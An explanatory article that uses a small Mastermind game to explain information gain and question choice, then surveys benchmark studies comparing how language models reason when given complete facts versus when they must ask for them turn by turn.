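# Why language models that solve single-shot puzzles can fail when they must gather the information turn by turn

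## How does gathering the information yourself differ from solving a puzzle that is already complete?

Researchers have mostly tested the reasoning of large language models on complete problems, such as a school mathematics question or a logic puzzle. In these single-shot puzzles, the prompt contains everything the model needs, and the model answers once. But much of the work people want from these models starts with incomplete information. A doctor meeting a new patient has to ask about symptoms before making a diagnosis, and a travel agent has to find out the client's budget and dates. A task is interactive when the model starts with too little information and must obtain the rest through its own queries. *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, using the terms passive and active reasoning.

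A model can be good at complete puzzles and still do badly when it has to collect the clues. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models answered logic problems correctly when the researchers supplied the missing facts, but often stopped asking before they had obtained those facts themselves. Most published measurements of this gap come from models that newer ones have since replaced, so a score means little without the model's name and the date. But interaction adds the same requirements to a puzzle for every model, and a game small enough to work out by hand shows what they are.

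### A game with sixteen codes

Mastermind is a two-player board game from the early 1970s. The codemaker hides a row of coloured pegs, and the codebreaker proposes rows until one matches. The standard game has four positions and six colours. *Yet Another Mastermind Strategy* (Kooi, 2005) explains the theory on a version with two positions and four colours, and *MastermindEval* (Golde, Haller and colleagues, 2025) includes that size in its tests of language models. If the digits 1 to 4 stand for the colours and repeats are allowed, this smaller version has 4 × 4 = 16 possible codes, from 11 to 44.

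After each guess, the codemaker announces how many pegs have the right colour in the right place, and how many more have a right colour in the wrong place. The second number is hard to define when colours repeat, and Knuth (1976), in *The Computer as Master Mind*, remarked that the manufacturers' own directions did not state the rule unambiguously. Knuth's exact version counts how often each colour occurs in the code and in the guess, takes the smaller count, and adds these up over all the colours. Subtracting the number of pegs in the right place from this total gives the second number. For example, if digits stand for colours, a guess of 11 against the code 13 scores one in the right place and none in the wrong place, because the code has only one 1 to match.

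At the start all 16 codes are possible. Koyama and Lai (1993), in *An Optimal Mastermind Strategy*, define the candidates as the codes consistent with every guess and hint so far, and this candidate set is what the codebreaker is trying to shrink. Since no colour or position is special yet, there are really only two opening guesses, one with two different colours and one with the same colour twice. Each possible score leaves a different group of candidates:

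| Score | Candidates after guess 12 | Candidates after guess 11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both in the right place | 12 | 11 |
| One in the right place | 11, 13, 14, 22, 32, 42 | 12, 13, 14, 21, 31, 41 |
| Both colours right, places swapped | 21 | cannot occur |
| One colour right, in the wrong place | 23, 24, 31, 41 | cannot occur |
| Nothing right | 33, 34, 43, 44 | 22, 23, 24, 32, 33, 34, 42, 43, 44 |

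Guess 12 splits the codes into groups of 1, 6, 1, 4 and 4. Guess 11 splits them into groups of 1, 6 and 9, and more than half the time the codebreaker ends up with the group of nine, so guess 12 looks better.

### What a guess is worth

The usual answer comes from information theory. A player's belief is the set of probabilities that the player gives to the candidates, and entropy measures how uncertain that belief is:

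H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

The sum runs over the candidates, p is the probability of each, and entropy is measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. Sixteen equally likely codes have an entropy of log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and finding the right one takes four yes-or-no questions if each question halves the remaining candidates.

A good guess should reduce the entropy, but the player has to choose it before hearing the score, so the best they can do is average over the possible replies. Coenen, Nelson and Gureckis (2018) describe the calculation in *Asking the right questions about the psychology of human inquiry*, a review of how people ask questions. The player works out the entropy that each possible reply would leave, averages these values weighted by the probability of each reply, and subtracts that average from the starting entropy. The difference is the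 expected information gain.

Guess 12 leaves the player with one code (0 bits) with probability 2/16, four codes (2 bits) with probability 8/16, or six codes (log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits) with probability 6/16. The average remaining uncertainty is about 1.97 bits, so the expected gain is 4 − 1.97 = 2.03 bits. For guess 11, the average is (6/16 × 2.58) + (9/16 × 3.17), or about 2.75 bits, so the expected gain is 1.25 bits.

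Once the score arrives, the player updates the belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying each candidate's probability by the chance of that score if the candidate were the true code, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. In Mastermind the code determines the score of each guess, so the multiplier is always 1 or 0, and updating amounts to crossing codes off a list. If the codemaker was known to favour doubles, or sometimes misreported a score, a list of candidates would not be enough, and the player would also have to track their probabilities.

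There are also sensible ways to value a question other than by the bits of information it provides. *What Makes a Good Query?* (Meder, Crupi and Nelson, 2022) compares information gain with probability gain, the improvement in the player's chance of naming the right answer straight after the reply. In one example, a biologist has to decide between two species, one of which has a prior probability of 70%. Looking at the specimen's claw provides more information than looking at its eye (0.19 bits against 0.10), but the claw leaves the chance of a correct classification at 70%, while the eye raises it to 77%.

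Kooi's example with playing cards illustrates the source of the disagreement. A player must name a card picked at random from a pack of 52 after asking one yes-or-no question. "Is it red?" yields one bit of information on average and "Is it the queen of hearts?" about 0.14, but the chance of then naming the card is 2 in 52 either way. The red question is better only if the player may ask again. In the small Mastermind game, guess 12 is better than guess 11 by both measures. By Kooi's argument, the chance of being right on the next guess is the number of groups divided by the number of codes, which is 5 in 16 after guess 12 and 3 in 16 after guess 11.

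### Playing on, and then printing the game

Suppose the codebreaker opens with 12 and learns that one colour is right but in the wrong place. Four candidates remain: 31, 41, 23 and 24. The codebreaker then guesses 31. If the code is 31, the game is over. If it is 41, the score is one colour in the right place. If it is 23, the score is one colour in the wrong place, and if it is 24, no colours match. Each candidate produces a different score, so the guess provides the 2 bits of information still missing, and any third guess will be correct.

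Other second guesses are less useful. Guessing 33 would leave two candidates whatever the score, a gain of 1 bit. Guessing 13 would separate all four candidates, as 31 does, but 13 is no longer a candidate itself, so it gives up the one-in-four chance of winning on that turn.

The right second guess also depends on the first score. If the codemaker had announced "nothing right", the candidates would have been 33, 34, 43 and 44. No single guess can tell all four apart, so even perfect play sometimes needs a fourth guess. In *Mastermind Revisited*, Goddard calculated that perfect play at this size takes 2.813 guesses on average and four at worst.

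The same game makes a single-shot puzzle if somebody else plays it first. Let the code be one of the four above, and print the guesses with their scores:

| Guess | Right colour, right place | Right colour, wrong place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0 | 1 |
| 31 | 0 | 1 |

The code is 23. It can't contain a 1, because the first line rules out the first place for it and the second line rules out the second. The misplaced colour in the first line must therefore be the 2, which belongs in the first place, and the misplaced colour in the second line must be the 3, which belongs in the second.

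Golde and colleagues built a benchmark with both forms. The model either plays the game itself or reads a game that a computer has played until only one code fits, then names that code. They made more than 30,000 finished games of various sizes. They reasoned that playing requires both deducing the code and choosing good guesses, while a finished game tests only deduction.

Knuth had printed a finished game as early as 1976, for the standard six colours and four positions. It is worth a look because it shows how much the solver of a finished game gets for free:

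| Guess | Right place | Wrong place | Candidates left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1122 | 1 | 0 | 256 |
| 1344 | 0 | 1 | 44 |
| 3526 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 1462 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The only code that fits is 3632, which a reader can find by checking codes against the four lines. Playing the game also requires choosing the guesses. After three guesses, seven codes remain. The fourth guess, 1462, is not among them, so the codebreaker knows that this guess cannot win. Knuth still called it "a brilliant stroke", because none of the seven remaining codes would have told the other six apart. Guessing 4625, for instance, could leave both 3662 and 5532 possible. To be sure of finishing on the fifth guess, the codebreaker has to think of using the fourth on a code that is certainly wrong, which a reader of the finished game never has to do.

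### Three decisions

The codebreaker has to choose what to ask, update after each reply, and decide when to stop asking and answer. The reader of a finished game doesn't have to choose questions or decide when to stop, but still has to combine the clues. The reader can do this in one pass, knowing that exactly one code fits. The codebreaker has to do it after every score, while several codes are still possible, and any mistake carries over into the choice of the next guess.

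Good play needs all three, and a player can be good at two of them and bad at the third. Kooi tested a strategy whose weakness is almost entirely in asking. It lists all 1,296 codes of the standard game in a fixed order and always guesses the first one consistent with the scores so far. Its updating is faultless, because it never guesses a code that the scores have ruled out, and it always finds the code. But its choice of guess hardly depends on how informative the guess is. It averages 5.765 guesses and sometimes needs nine, while the best possible average is 4.340. In the small game, a codebreaker who opens with 11, 22 and 33 has the same fault. If the code is 23, these guesses leave both 23 and 32 possible, and the game lasts four or five guesses instead of three.

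A codebreaker updates badly if they ask 12 and 31, as in the finished game, and then answer 32. No other questions would have been better, and the scores left only one possible code, 23. The player found the right two colours but put them in places that the scores had excluded.

The decision to stop asking is harder to see in Mastermind, because every guess is both a query and an answer, and a wrong guess uses up only a turn. If the rules let the codebreaker announce the code only once, when to stop becomes a separate decision. After the first score in the example, four candidates remain. A player who announces 31 at that point will be wrong three times in four, despite having asked a good question and crossed off the right codes. The information is sufficient when only one possible answer remains, and an answer given before then is premature. The opposite fault is to keep asking after that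 point, which wastes turns but does no other harm.

The final result alone does not show which of the three steps went wrong, or whether any did. The player who announces 31 too early still wins a quarter of the time. Golde and colleagues saw many models keep guessing wrongly when only one code was still possible, probably because the models had not worked out what the scores implied, though this could be mistaken for a failure to stop. To tell which step failed, an experimenter has to measure each one separately. Huang and colleagues record whether the facts a model collected determine the answer, whatever answer it then gives. They also gave different models the same completed record of questions and replies, and only some answered correctly. Because the questions were the same, the difference must come from how the models used the replies.

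### Two strategies to measure against

The simplest standard for judging how well a player asks questions comes from Twenty Questions, the parlour game in which one player thinks of something and the other has twenty yes-or-no questions to identify it. The strategy is to halve the remaining candidates with each question. *Synthetic versus analytic approaches to protein and DNA structure determination*, which likens the game to laboratory work on molecules, uses the example of guessing a whole number between 1 and 100. On average, "Is it 1?" yields about 0.08 bits of information, "Is it greater than 80?" about 0.72, and "Is it greater than 50?" exactly 1, the most any yes-or-no question can yield. Seven halvings are enough to identify one of a hundred numbers, and twenty are enough for one of 2²⁰, a little over a million.

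If all candidates are equally likely, halving them gives the most information per question and minimizes the number of questions needed in the worst case. If some are more likely than others, the player should split the probability in half instead of the number of candidates. People have to learn to ask questions this way. According to the experiments reviewed in *How basic-level objects facilitate question-asking in a categorization task*, younger children tend to ask about one object at a time ("Is it a dog?"), and between the ages of 4 and 10 they shift towards questions that exclude many at once ("Does the animal fly?").

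Mastermind has up to 14 possible scores per guess, so halving does not apply directly. Knuth's rule is instead a minimax rule, meaning that it minimises the worst case. For every possible guess, the player finds the largest group of candidates that any score could leave, then chooses the guess for which this group is smallest. If several guesses tie, the player prefers one that could itself be the code, and after that the lowest number. The first guess is 1122, which leaves at most 256 of the 1,296 codes, whereas 1111 could leave 625. Knuth showed by computer that the rule always finds the code within five guesses.

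It does not aim at a low average, and other rules do better there. Kooi ran several of them on all 1,296 codes, and Koyama and Lai found the best possible average by exhaustive search:

| How the player chooses the next guess | First guess | Average guesses | Most guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest worst-case group (Knuth) | 1122 | 4.476 | 5 |
| Highest expected information gain | 1234 | 4.415 | 6 |
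| Smallest expected group | 1123 | 4.395 | 6 |
| Largest number of groups | 1123 | 4.373 | 6 |
| Exhaustive search (Koyama and Lai) | 1123 | 4.340 | 6 |

Kooi was surprised that expected information gain, which has the best theory behind it, does worse than counting the groups. This is probably partly because the first four rules all look only one guess ahead. As Meder and colleagues point out, the best next question is not always the best start to a series of questions. The shortfall is small, at less than a tenth of a guess per game, so expected information gain is still a fair measure of a single question, although it does not define perfect play.

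Knuth's rule has the same limit, even when judged only by its worst case. Goddard found sizes of the game in which it doesn't achieve the shortest guaranteed finish. With two colours and five positions, for example, it opens with 11112, but the codebreaker needs to open with 11122. In the standard game, Koyama and Lai adjusted their optimal strategy so that it always finishes within five guesses, and the total over all 1,296 codes rose by only one guess, from 5,625 to 5,626.

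## Does the same model do worse when it has to ask for the facts?

In most experiments, the same model does worse when it has to ask for the facts, but the size of the drop varies a lot, and a few experiments find no drop or even an improvement. These experiments give one model both versions of a task, and the versions tend to differ in more than who gathers the facts, which can hide a gap or create one. For example, the interactive version may allow several attempts where the single-shot version allows one, or the single-shot version may provide more information than any model could collect by asking.

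### Mastermind, played and printed

In March 2025, Golde and colleagues had each model play 100 games of Mastermind at each size. They also had it read 100 finished games in which only one code still fitted the scores. The model could keep guessing up to a set limit when it played, but had only one attempt when it read a finished game. In each cell below, the first number is the share of finished games in which the model named the code, and the second is the share of its own games that it won.

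| Model | 2 positions, 4 colours | 3 positions, 5 colours | 4 positions, 6 colours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 0.99 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.62 / 1.00 | 0.14 / 0.77 | 0.03 / 0.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.09 / 0.73 | 0.00 / 0.34 |
| Phi-4 | 0.50 / 0.85 | 0.12 / 0.52 | 0.03 / 0.30 |

OpenAI's o3-mini is a reasoning model, trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it replies. At the standard size, it deduces 99% of the codes from finished games but wins only 86% of the games it plays itself, even though playing allows more attempts. The gap appears only at that size and is uncertain by several points, since o3-mini won 92% of its games with five positions and seven colours, which should be harder. Its win rate then fell to 60% with six positions and eight colours, and to 29% with seven positions and nine colours. Golde and colleagues report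 no results for finished games that large, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall comes from choosing guesses badly.

The other three models go the opposite way. At the standard size, GPT-4o deduces 0.03 of the codes but wins 0.33 of its games. This is probably because a player who guesses wrong can guess again, as Golde and colleagues also suggest. In the 16-code game, even a player who ignores the scores gets another one-in-sixteen chance with each new guess. Random guessing hardly helps in the standard game, which has 1,296 codes, so GPT-4o must have used the scores there at least enough to get close and then try several possibilities.

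Golde and colleagues also recorded how often a player named the code on the next guess once its own game had narrowed the possibilities to one, and the results support this explanation. GPT-4o's rates were 0.67, 0.17 and 0.09, from the smallest game size to the standard one, nearly as low as its rates on finished games. It was hardly better at deducing codes in its own games, and won more of them because it was allowed several wrong guesses. Its higher score therefore does not show that it gathers information well. A fairer test would let the player announce only one code, or give the reader as many attempts as the player.

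The same count makes o3-mini's result harder to interpret. When its own standard-size game had left only one possible code, o3-mini guessed that code next at a rate of 0.78, compared with 0.99 for the finished games. Knuth's algorithm chose the guesses in the finished games, and those guesses may have left a shorter or clearer record than o3-mini's own. Part of the gap may therefore come from reading a messier record, though that record would still be the result of o3-mini's poor earlier guesses.

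*Theory of Space* (2026) makes a similar comparison with later models in multi-room environments. A model either explores the rooms itself or reads the record of a program that explored them by fixed rules. The models scored lower when they explored for themselves. This gap grew with the size of the environment, but it grew least for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 tended to go straight to each newly discovered door, often leaving the current room partly unexplored.

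### Every reply at once

Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, removed the advantage of extra attempts by letting a model ask many questions but submit only one answer. They built 474 games as computer programs, each hiding a set, a sequence, a tree or a network. Some games require deduction from stated rules, while others require inferring a rule from examples or reasoning back from an outcome to its most likely cause. Each game has five levels of difficulty, which makes 2,370 tasks.

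GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 drafted more than 2,000 candidate games. The researchers dropped games that the same models won more than 90% or less than 10% of the time in trial runs, then removed about 70 more that were ambiguous or badly calibrated.

At the start of a game, the model sees only the rules. On each turn it sends a question or a final answer in a fixed format, and the program replies truthfully to questions. The game ends when the model submits an answer, runs out of turns, or sends a message in the wrong format. In the simplest example, the program hides a number from 1 to 4. The model can always identify it by asking "Is it odd?" and "Is it above 2?", but it can also ask direct questions such as "Does it equal 3?"

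For the comparison, Fan and colleagues had the program answer every question that the rules allow, and gave four of the models all the replies at once:

| Model | Success when asking its own questions | Success with every reply supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 45.5% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-max | 43.7% | 46.3% |

Two of the four models gain nothing from full information, and the largest gain is under six points. GPT-5.4 still fails 45% of the games when it is given every reply, so missing facts probably explain only a small part of its failures.

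However, a complete set of replies can be hard to use. In the number game it would include a "yes" to one of the "does it equal" questions, which gives the answer away. But in a larger game the model may have to find the few useful replies among many redundant ones, while a model that asks good questions has only a few replies to read. Irrelevant text does hurt these models. When Fan and colleagues inserted meaningless text into the rules and replies, GPT-5.4's score fell from 49.2% to 42.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 74.2% to 70.3%. Full information may therefore have both helped and hurt, with the two effects roughly cancelling out.

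Formatting errors also affect the comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended 316 games with a message in the wrong format, compared with 122 for GPT-5.4. If those counts cover all 2,370 tasks, these errors account for about half of Gemini's failures when it asks its own questions, but only a tenth of GPT-5.4's. Gemini might benefit even more from asking if it made fewer of them.

### Only the missing facts

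A cleaner control is to give the model only the facts it should have asked for. Huang and colleagues did this with logic problems in August 2026. Each problem gives a list of rules about a person called Alice, some facts about her, and a question such as whether she is smart. One rule might be that she is smart if she is both plain and proud.

The researchers withheld facts so that the minimum number needed to guarantee an answer, whatever their values, was one, two or three. In the interactive form, the model asks about one attribute per turn and chooses when to answer, up to a limit of ten turns. In the control, it receives the values of the missing facts at the start and only has to draw the conclusion.

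| Model | One fact missing: supplied / must ask | Three facts missing: supplied / must ask | Three missing: collected enough to be sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 100% / 98.3% | 100% / 95.3% | 90.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B, high effort | 98.5% / 93.3% | 97.7% / 90.0% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% / 89.8% | 100% / 84.3% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 85.5% / 85.8% | 85.2% / 71.0% | 56.0% |
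| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 88.5% / 84.0% | 97.6% / 61.8% | 27.5% |

These models can mostly do the reasoning but lack the facts. When one fact is missing, having to ask for it lowers scores by between zero and about ten points. When three are missing, the drop ranges from under five points for gpt-oss-120B to 36 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

These figures understate the problem, because the answer is always yes or no, both equally common, so a random guess is right half the time. Qwen3-30B-Thinking collected enough information in only 27.5% of the problems with three missing facts. If it got all of those right and guessed at random on the rest, it would score about 64%, close to its actual 61.8%. Most of its correct answers beyond the 27.5% may therefore be lucky guesses.

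Huang and colleagues did not run the control on GPT-5 or the Gemini models, but the models' interactive scores give some idea of the likely result. GPT-5 answered 97.3% of the problems correctly with three facts missing, so any gap must be small. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 69.8% correctly and had enough information in only 38.0%, so its gap is probably large. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest interactive score in Fan and colleagues' tests, so good performance on one set of games may not reflect a general skill.

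An earlier study with pictures adds a third condition, in which the model gets no clues. In *When Seeing Is not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed models eight images and asked them to find the one that the researchers had picked. Without clues, accuracy was close to chance, or about one in eight. It rose to about 0.54 on average when the models could ask yes-or-no questions, and to roughly 0.83 when they were given a full description of the target. Asking questions therefore improved accuracy by about three-fifths as much as the description did.

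Three well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one of eight images, and the models had ten turns. But the comparison somewhat favours a model that reads a full description, which contains much more detail than a few yes-or-no replies. The program that answered the questions also occasionally made mistakes, although human checkers judged 94% to 100% of its replies reasonable, depending on the model asking.

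The gap shrank as the models got larger. The large models scored above 0.9 when they were given the description and fell slightly short of that when they had to ask. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, scored below 0.5 even with the description, so its main problem was probably matching words to pictures. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Newer models on larger tasks

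The newest paired comparison finds a much bigger gap. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four models in November 2026 on 43 planning tasks, such as assigning drivers to routes or staff to shifts. The model's records are incomplete or out of date. A simulated staff member, called the operator, knows what has changed, for instance that one vehicle must be back by 10:00 today. In one condition, the model can question the operator before submitting a plan. In the other, it gets all the hidden facts at the start.

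Tang and colleagues score the first plan in both conditions, before the model has any feedback, so neither condition benefits from extra attempts. A loss of 0 means the best possible plan, and a loss of 1 usually means a plan that nobody could carry out.

| Model | Loss with all facts supplied | Loss when it must ask | Questions per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.03 | 0.60 | 8.2 |
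| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.06 | 0.80 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.26 | 0.82 | 5.9 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.6 |

GPT-6.1 Sol plans almost perfectly when it is given the facts, but 58% of its first plans are unworkable when it has to ask for them. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asks, so its score mostly measures planning from bad records.

Some of this gap comes from the rules of the test. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so asking "Are there any other constraints?" reveals nothing, and the operator sends at most 15 messages. On the largest tasks, with many flights, vessels or clients, even an excellent questioner might fail to find every change. Tang and colleagues do not report how well the best possible questioner would do, so it isn't clear how much of the gap is avoidable.

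The easy tasks are better evidence of a real weakness. In these tasks, the model only has to choose among six or seven listed plans, and two hidden facts matter. GPT-6.1 Sol's loss was 0.00 when it was given the facts and 0.18 when it had to ask for them, although it asked only 3.3 questions per task on average and could have asked more. After the operator rejected a plan, at most two revisions brought the loss down to 0.01. As with GPT-4o at Mastermind, a score taken after several attempts would have hidden most of the problem.

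The gap does not depend on the simulated operator. When 19 people played the operator on 22 of the tasks, 32.9% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's first plans were unworkable if it had to ask for the hidden facts, compared with 6.3% if it received them all in the first message.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SLDBench v2*, found a similar drop when AI agents had to find a scaling law, a task closer to scientific research. A scaling law is a formula, based on the results of smaller training runs, that predicts how well a large AI model will perform. In the passive version, the agent receives the results of all the available runs. In the active version, it sees a priced list of runs, buys the results it wants, and decides when it has enough. Meng and colleagues test the formulas from both versions on the same hidden set of larger runs. They measure the fit by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions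 and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

Across 30 tasks, the eight systems had median R² scores between 0.72 and 0.75 when they were given all the data, and between 0.24 and 0.57 when they had to choose which data to acquire. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the least, from 0.75 to 0.57, while Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped from 0.75 to 0.26. A system's score with all the data only weakly predicted its score when it had to choose (rank correlation 0.21).

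The agents had no spending limit, but the researchers told them that cost would be reported alongside accuracy, so some of the loss may reflect deliberate saving. Claude Opus 5.5 typically spent 4% of what the full set would have cost. Still, spending more did not guarantee a good formula. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash both had a median spend of about 18%, but the median R² was 0.56 for Kimi K3 and 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

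### When asking costs nothing

Meng and colleagues also have the best evidence on whether receiving data turn by turn is harmful in itself. In 67 of the active runs, the agent bought every result on the list, so it had the same data as in the passive version. The median difference in R² between these runs and their passive counterparts was close to zero. This isn't a randomised test, because the agents chose whether to buy everything, but it suggests that receiving data in stages does little harm and that the loss comes from the results the agents didn't buy.

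Gathering information can even improve the result. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) asks models to propose scientific hypotheses, either from papers the researchers supply or from papers the model finds itself. The 28 models scored 0.33 points higher on average when they searched for themselves. The researchers then gave each model the papers it had found, this time all at once, and most of the advantage disappeared. The papers accounted for only 0.08 points, which could easily be chance, and the search process accounted for the other 0.25. Searching also involved more steps and the use of tools, so the gain may come from the extra work as much as from choosing what to read. Unlike a logic puzzle, the task also has no single correct answer.

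People sometimes benefit from asking too. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), participants had to identify which objects together caused an effect. Those who ran their own tests had an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.45 for those who only watched. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's, and their accuracy was 0.12. Choosing the tests seems to help people when the results answer the question they had in mind.

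No single number describes the gap, partly because the studies use different scales. The comparisons by Huang, Tang and Meng and their colleagues are the most informative, because they supply facts the model could in principle have obtained itself and score one answer in each form. On short logic problems, where the rules indicate what to ask about, the strongest models lose a few points at most when they have to ask, while weaker ones can lose more than thirty. On planning tasks, where any of many records might be out of date, even GPT-6.1 Sol goes from nearly perfect plans to mostly unworkable ones. The gap disappears when a model collects everything it needs. The clearest cases of a model doing better when it has to gather the facts are in Mastermind, and they occur because it gets more attempts than a model that is given the facts at the start.

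## How often do models win deduction games, and in how many turns?

How often a model wins depends heavily on the game and on the model's age. In deduction games published in 2025 and early 2026, the best model in each test won between 18% and 82% of its games. By November 2026, the strongest models had almost perfect scores on a different set of interactive games. Most of these studies also report how many turns a model needed, but that number is easy to misread because it usually leaves out the games the model lost.

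### Finding a code from hidden rules

*TurnBench-MS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the board game Turing Machine for language models. The player has to find a three-digit code with digits from 1 to 5, out of 125 possible codes. The game provides four to six verifiers, which are tests that a code can pass or fail. The player sees two to nine possible rules for each verifier, but not which one is active. Only one code satisfies all the active rules.

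In each round, the player proposes a code and checks it against up to three verifiers, one at a time. The player then either submits a final answer or starts another round with a new code. The first submission ends the game, whether or not it is correct.

For example, one verifier compares the second digit with the third, and its active rule is "less than", "equal to" or "greater than". If the player proposes 243 and it passes, the rule must be "greater than", which 50 of the 125 codes satisfy. If it fails, the rule is one of the other two, and 75 codes remain. A proposal can therefore help the player even if it is very different from the answer.

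In the harder mode, Nightmare, the game secretly swaps the verifiers, so a query to one returns the reply of another. A pass for 243 might then come from a verifier that checks only the first digit, and so give no information about the other two. The player has to work out the swaps as well as the rules. Four verifiers can be matched with their replies in up to 24 ways, and six in up to 720.

The models played 270 games in the standard mode and, for the reasoning models only, 45 in the harder one. Five people who had never played before also took part, using a screen that showed the same text as the models received. The instructions asked for few rounds and few queries but put accuracy first. These are the results when the models wrote out their reasoning before each choice:

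| Player | Standard mode: won | Turns per win | Harder mode: won | Turns per win |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini-high | 81.5% | 16 | 11.1% | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5% | 13 | 17.8% | 16 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 63.0% | 13 | 6.7% | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.0% | 15 | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.6% | 17 | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.2% | 6 | – | – |
| Average human | 96% | 20 | 94.2% | 38 |
| Best human | 100% | 18 | 100% | 40 |

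A turn here is probably one step of a round, such as a proposal or a query, because o4-mini-high's wins took 16 turns but only seven verifier queries. The best human player scored 100% in both modes, which the paper's abstract gives as the human score.

In the standard mode, the best model, o4-mini-high, is not far behind the average person, and most of the difference comes from the hard games. It won 93.3% of the easy games and 61.1% of the hard ones, while people won 94.7% of the hard ones. Out of 270 games, o4-mini-high won eight more than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a difference that could be due to chance.

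The harder mode separates people from models much more clearly. Gemini 2.5 Flash won eight of 45 games (17.8%), o4-mini-high won five, and DeepSeek R1 won three. These counts are too small to rank the three models, but their distance from the human average is far too large to be due to luck.

### Programs, stories and circuits

In Fan and colleagues' executable games, the final answer counts as a turn. The last column gives what they call efficiency, the success rate divided by the average number of turns.

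| Model | Games won | Turns per win | Success ÷ turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 6.8 | 10.96 |
| Claude 4.5 | 73.6% | 12.9 | 5.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 6.9 | 9.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 7.9 | 6.21 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 45.5% | 13.6 | 3.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.1% | 7.4 | 5.99 |
| Qwen3-max | 43.7% | 10.1 | 4.33 |

Only about a quarter of these games involve deduction in the strict sense, and the models do better on those. GPT-5.4 wins about 66% of the deductive games but only 37% of those that require reasoning back from an outcome to its likely cause, while Gemini 3.1 Pro wins about 81% and 68%. These averages are weighted by the number of games of each kind. The models rarely lose by running out of turns, which happened twice to GPT-5.4 and 20 times to DeepSeek-3.2.

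Success rates are much lower when the player has to think of the possible answers as well as eliminate them. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues) tested this in March 2026 with situation puzzles, which are short stories that seem to make no sense until the player finds the hidden explanation. In a well-known example, a man asks a barman for a glass of water, the barman points a gun at him, and the man says thank you and leaves. The explanation is that the man had hiccups and the fright cured them.

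Yue and colleagues gave each model 46 such puzzles and 20 rounds per puzzle. In each round, the model could ask a question or propose an explanation. A wrong explanation used up the round but didn't end the game. A second language model, which had the solution, answered questions with "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant".

None of the six models solved any puzzle without asking questions. With 20 rounds, Gemini 3 Flash solved 30.4%, GPT-5-mini 17.4%, DeepSeek-V3.2 15.2% and Qwen3-max 4.3% (two puzzles). Replacing the model that judged the answers changed the scores but rarely the models' ranking. Several of the models tested were small, fast versions, so the best models of March 2026 might have done better.

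Google researchers had found similar weaknesses in August 2025 in *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025). In one task, the player sends inputs to unknown logic circuits and then predicts the output for every possible input. The circuits have 24 possible inputs in total and the player can test only 18, so it must infer at least six outputs. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 32.2% and the cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 7.2%.

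Another of the paper's tasks was much easier. The player has to find a five-letter word from a list of 40 and learns after each guess how close it was. The paper's table gives an average of 2.4 turns for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 12.9 for GPT-4o. The text gives 5.37 turns for this task, so the figures are only a rough guide.

The same model can do well in one game and poorly in another. In Wordle, a player has six guesses to find a five-letter word. On Snorkel AI's *Snorkel Wordle Benchmark*, which uses 100 uncommon words, o4-mini scored 91.9% and GPT-5 scored 94%. But o4-mini-high, which is o4-mini with more reasoning, won only 11.1% of the harder Turing Machine games.

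Gemini 2.5 Flash won most of its standard Turing Machine games, but agents based on it and GPT-4o-mini did poorly in a text version of the board game Clue, where players work out who committed a murder. In *How Clued up are LLMs?*, Ansell and Toney had six of these agents play 18 games against one another, and only four games ended with a correct accusation.

### Fast wins and missing losses

A low average number of turns per win can mean that a model is skilled or that it wins only easy games. Suppose a test has ten easy games that take 4 turns each to win and ten hard ones that take 16. A model that wins them all averages 10 turns per win. A model that wins only the easy games averages 4, because the average excludes lost games.

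Weak models can have low average turn counts. Qwen 2.5 7B, among the lowest scorers on TurnBench, won only six of its 270 games, all six of them easy, yet its average of 6 turns is the lowest in the standard mode. On the situation puzzles, Kimi-k2 was the fastest solver, at 12.3 turns per solved puzzle, although it was one of the weakest players. Gemini 3 Flash solved the most puzzles and needed 13.3 turns for each.

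Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics. They gave the models 52 hard problems and let them ask whether intermediate claims were correct. Qwen3-max took the fewest turns per solved problem, at 5.2, but solved only 46.2% of the problems. Grok-4.1-fast solved 76.9% and took eight or nine turns.

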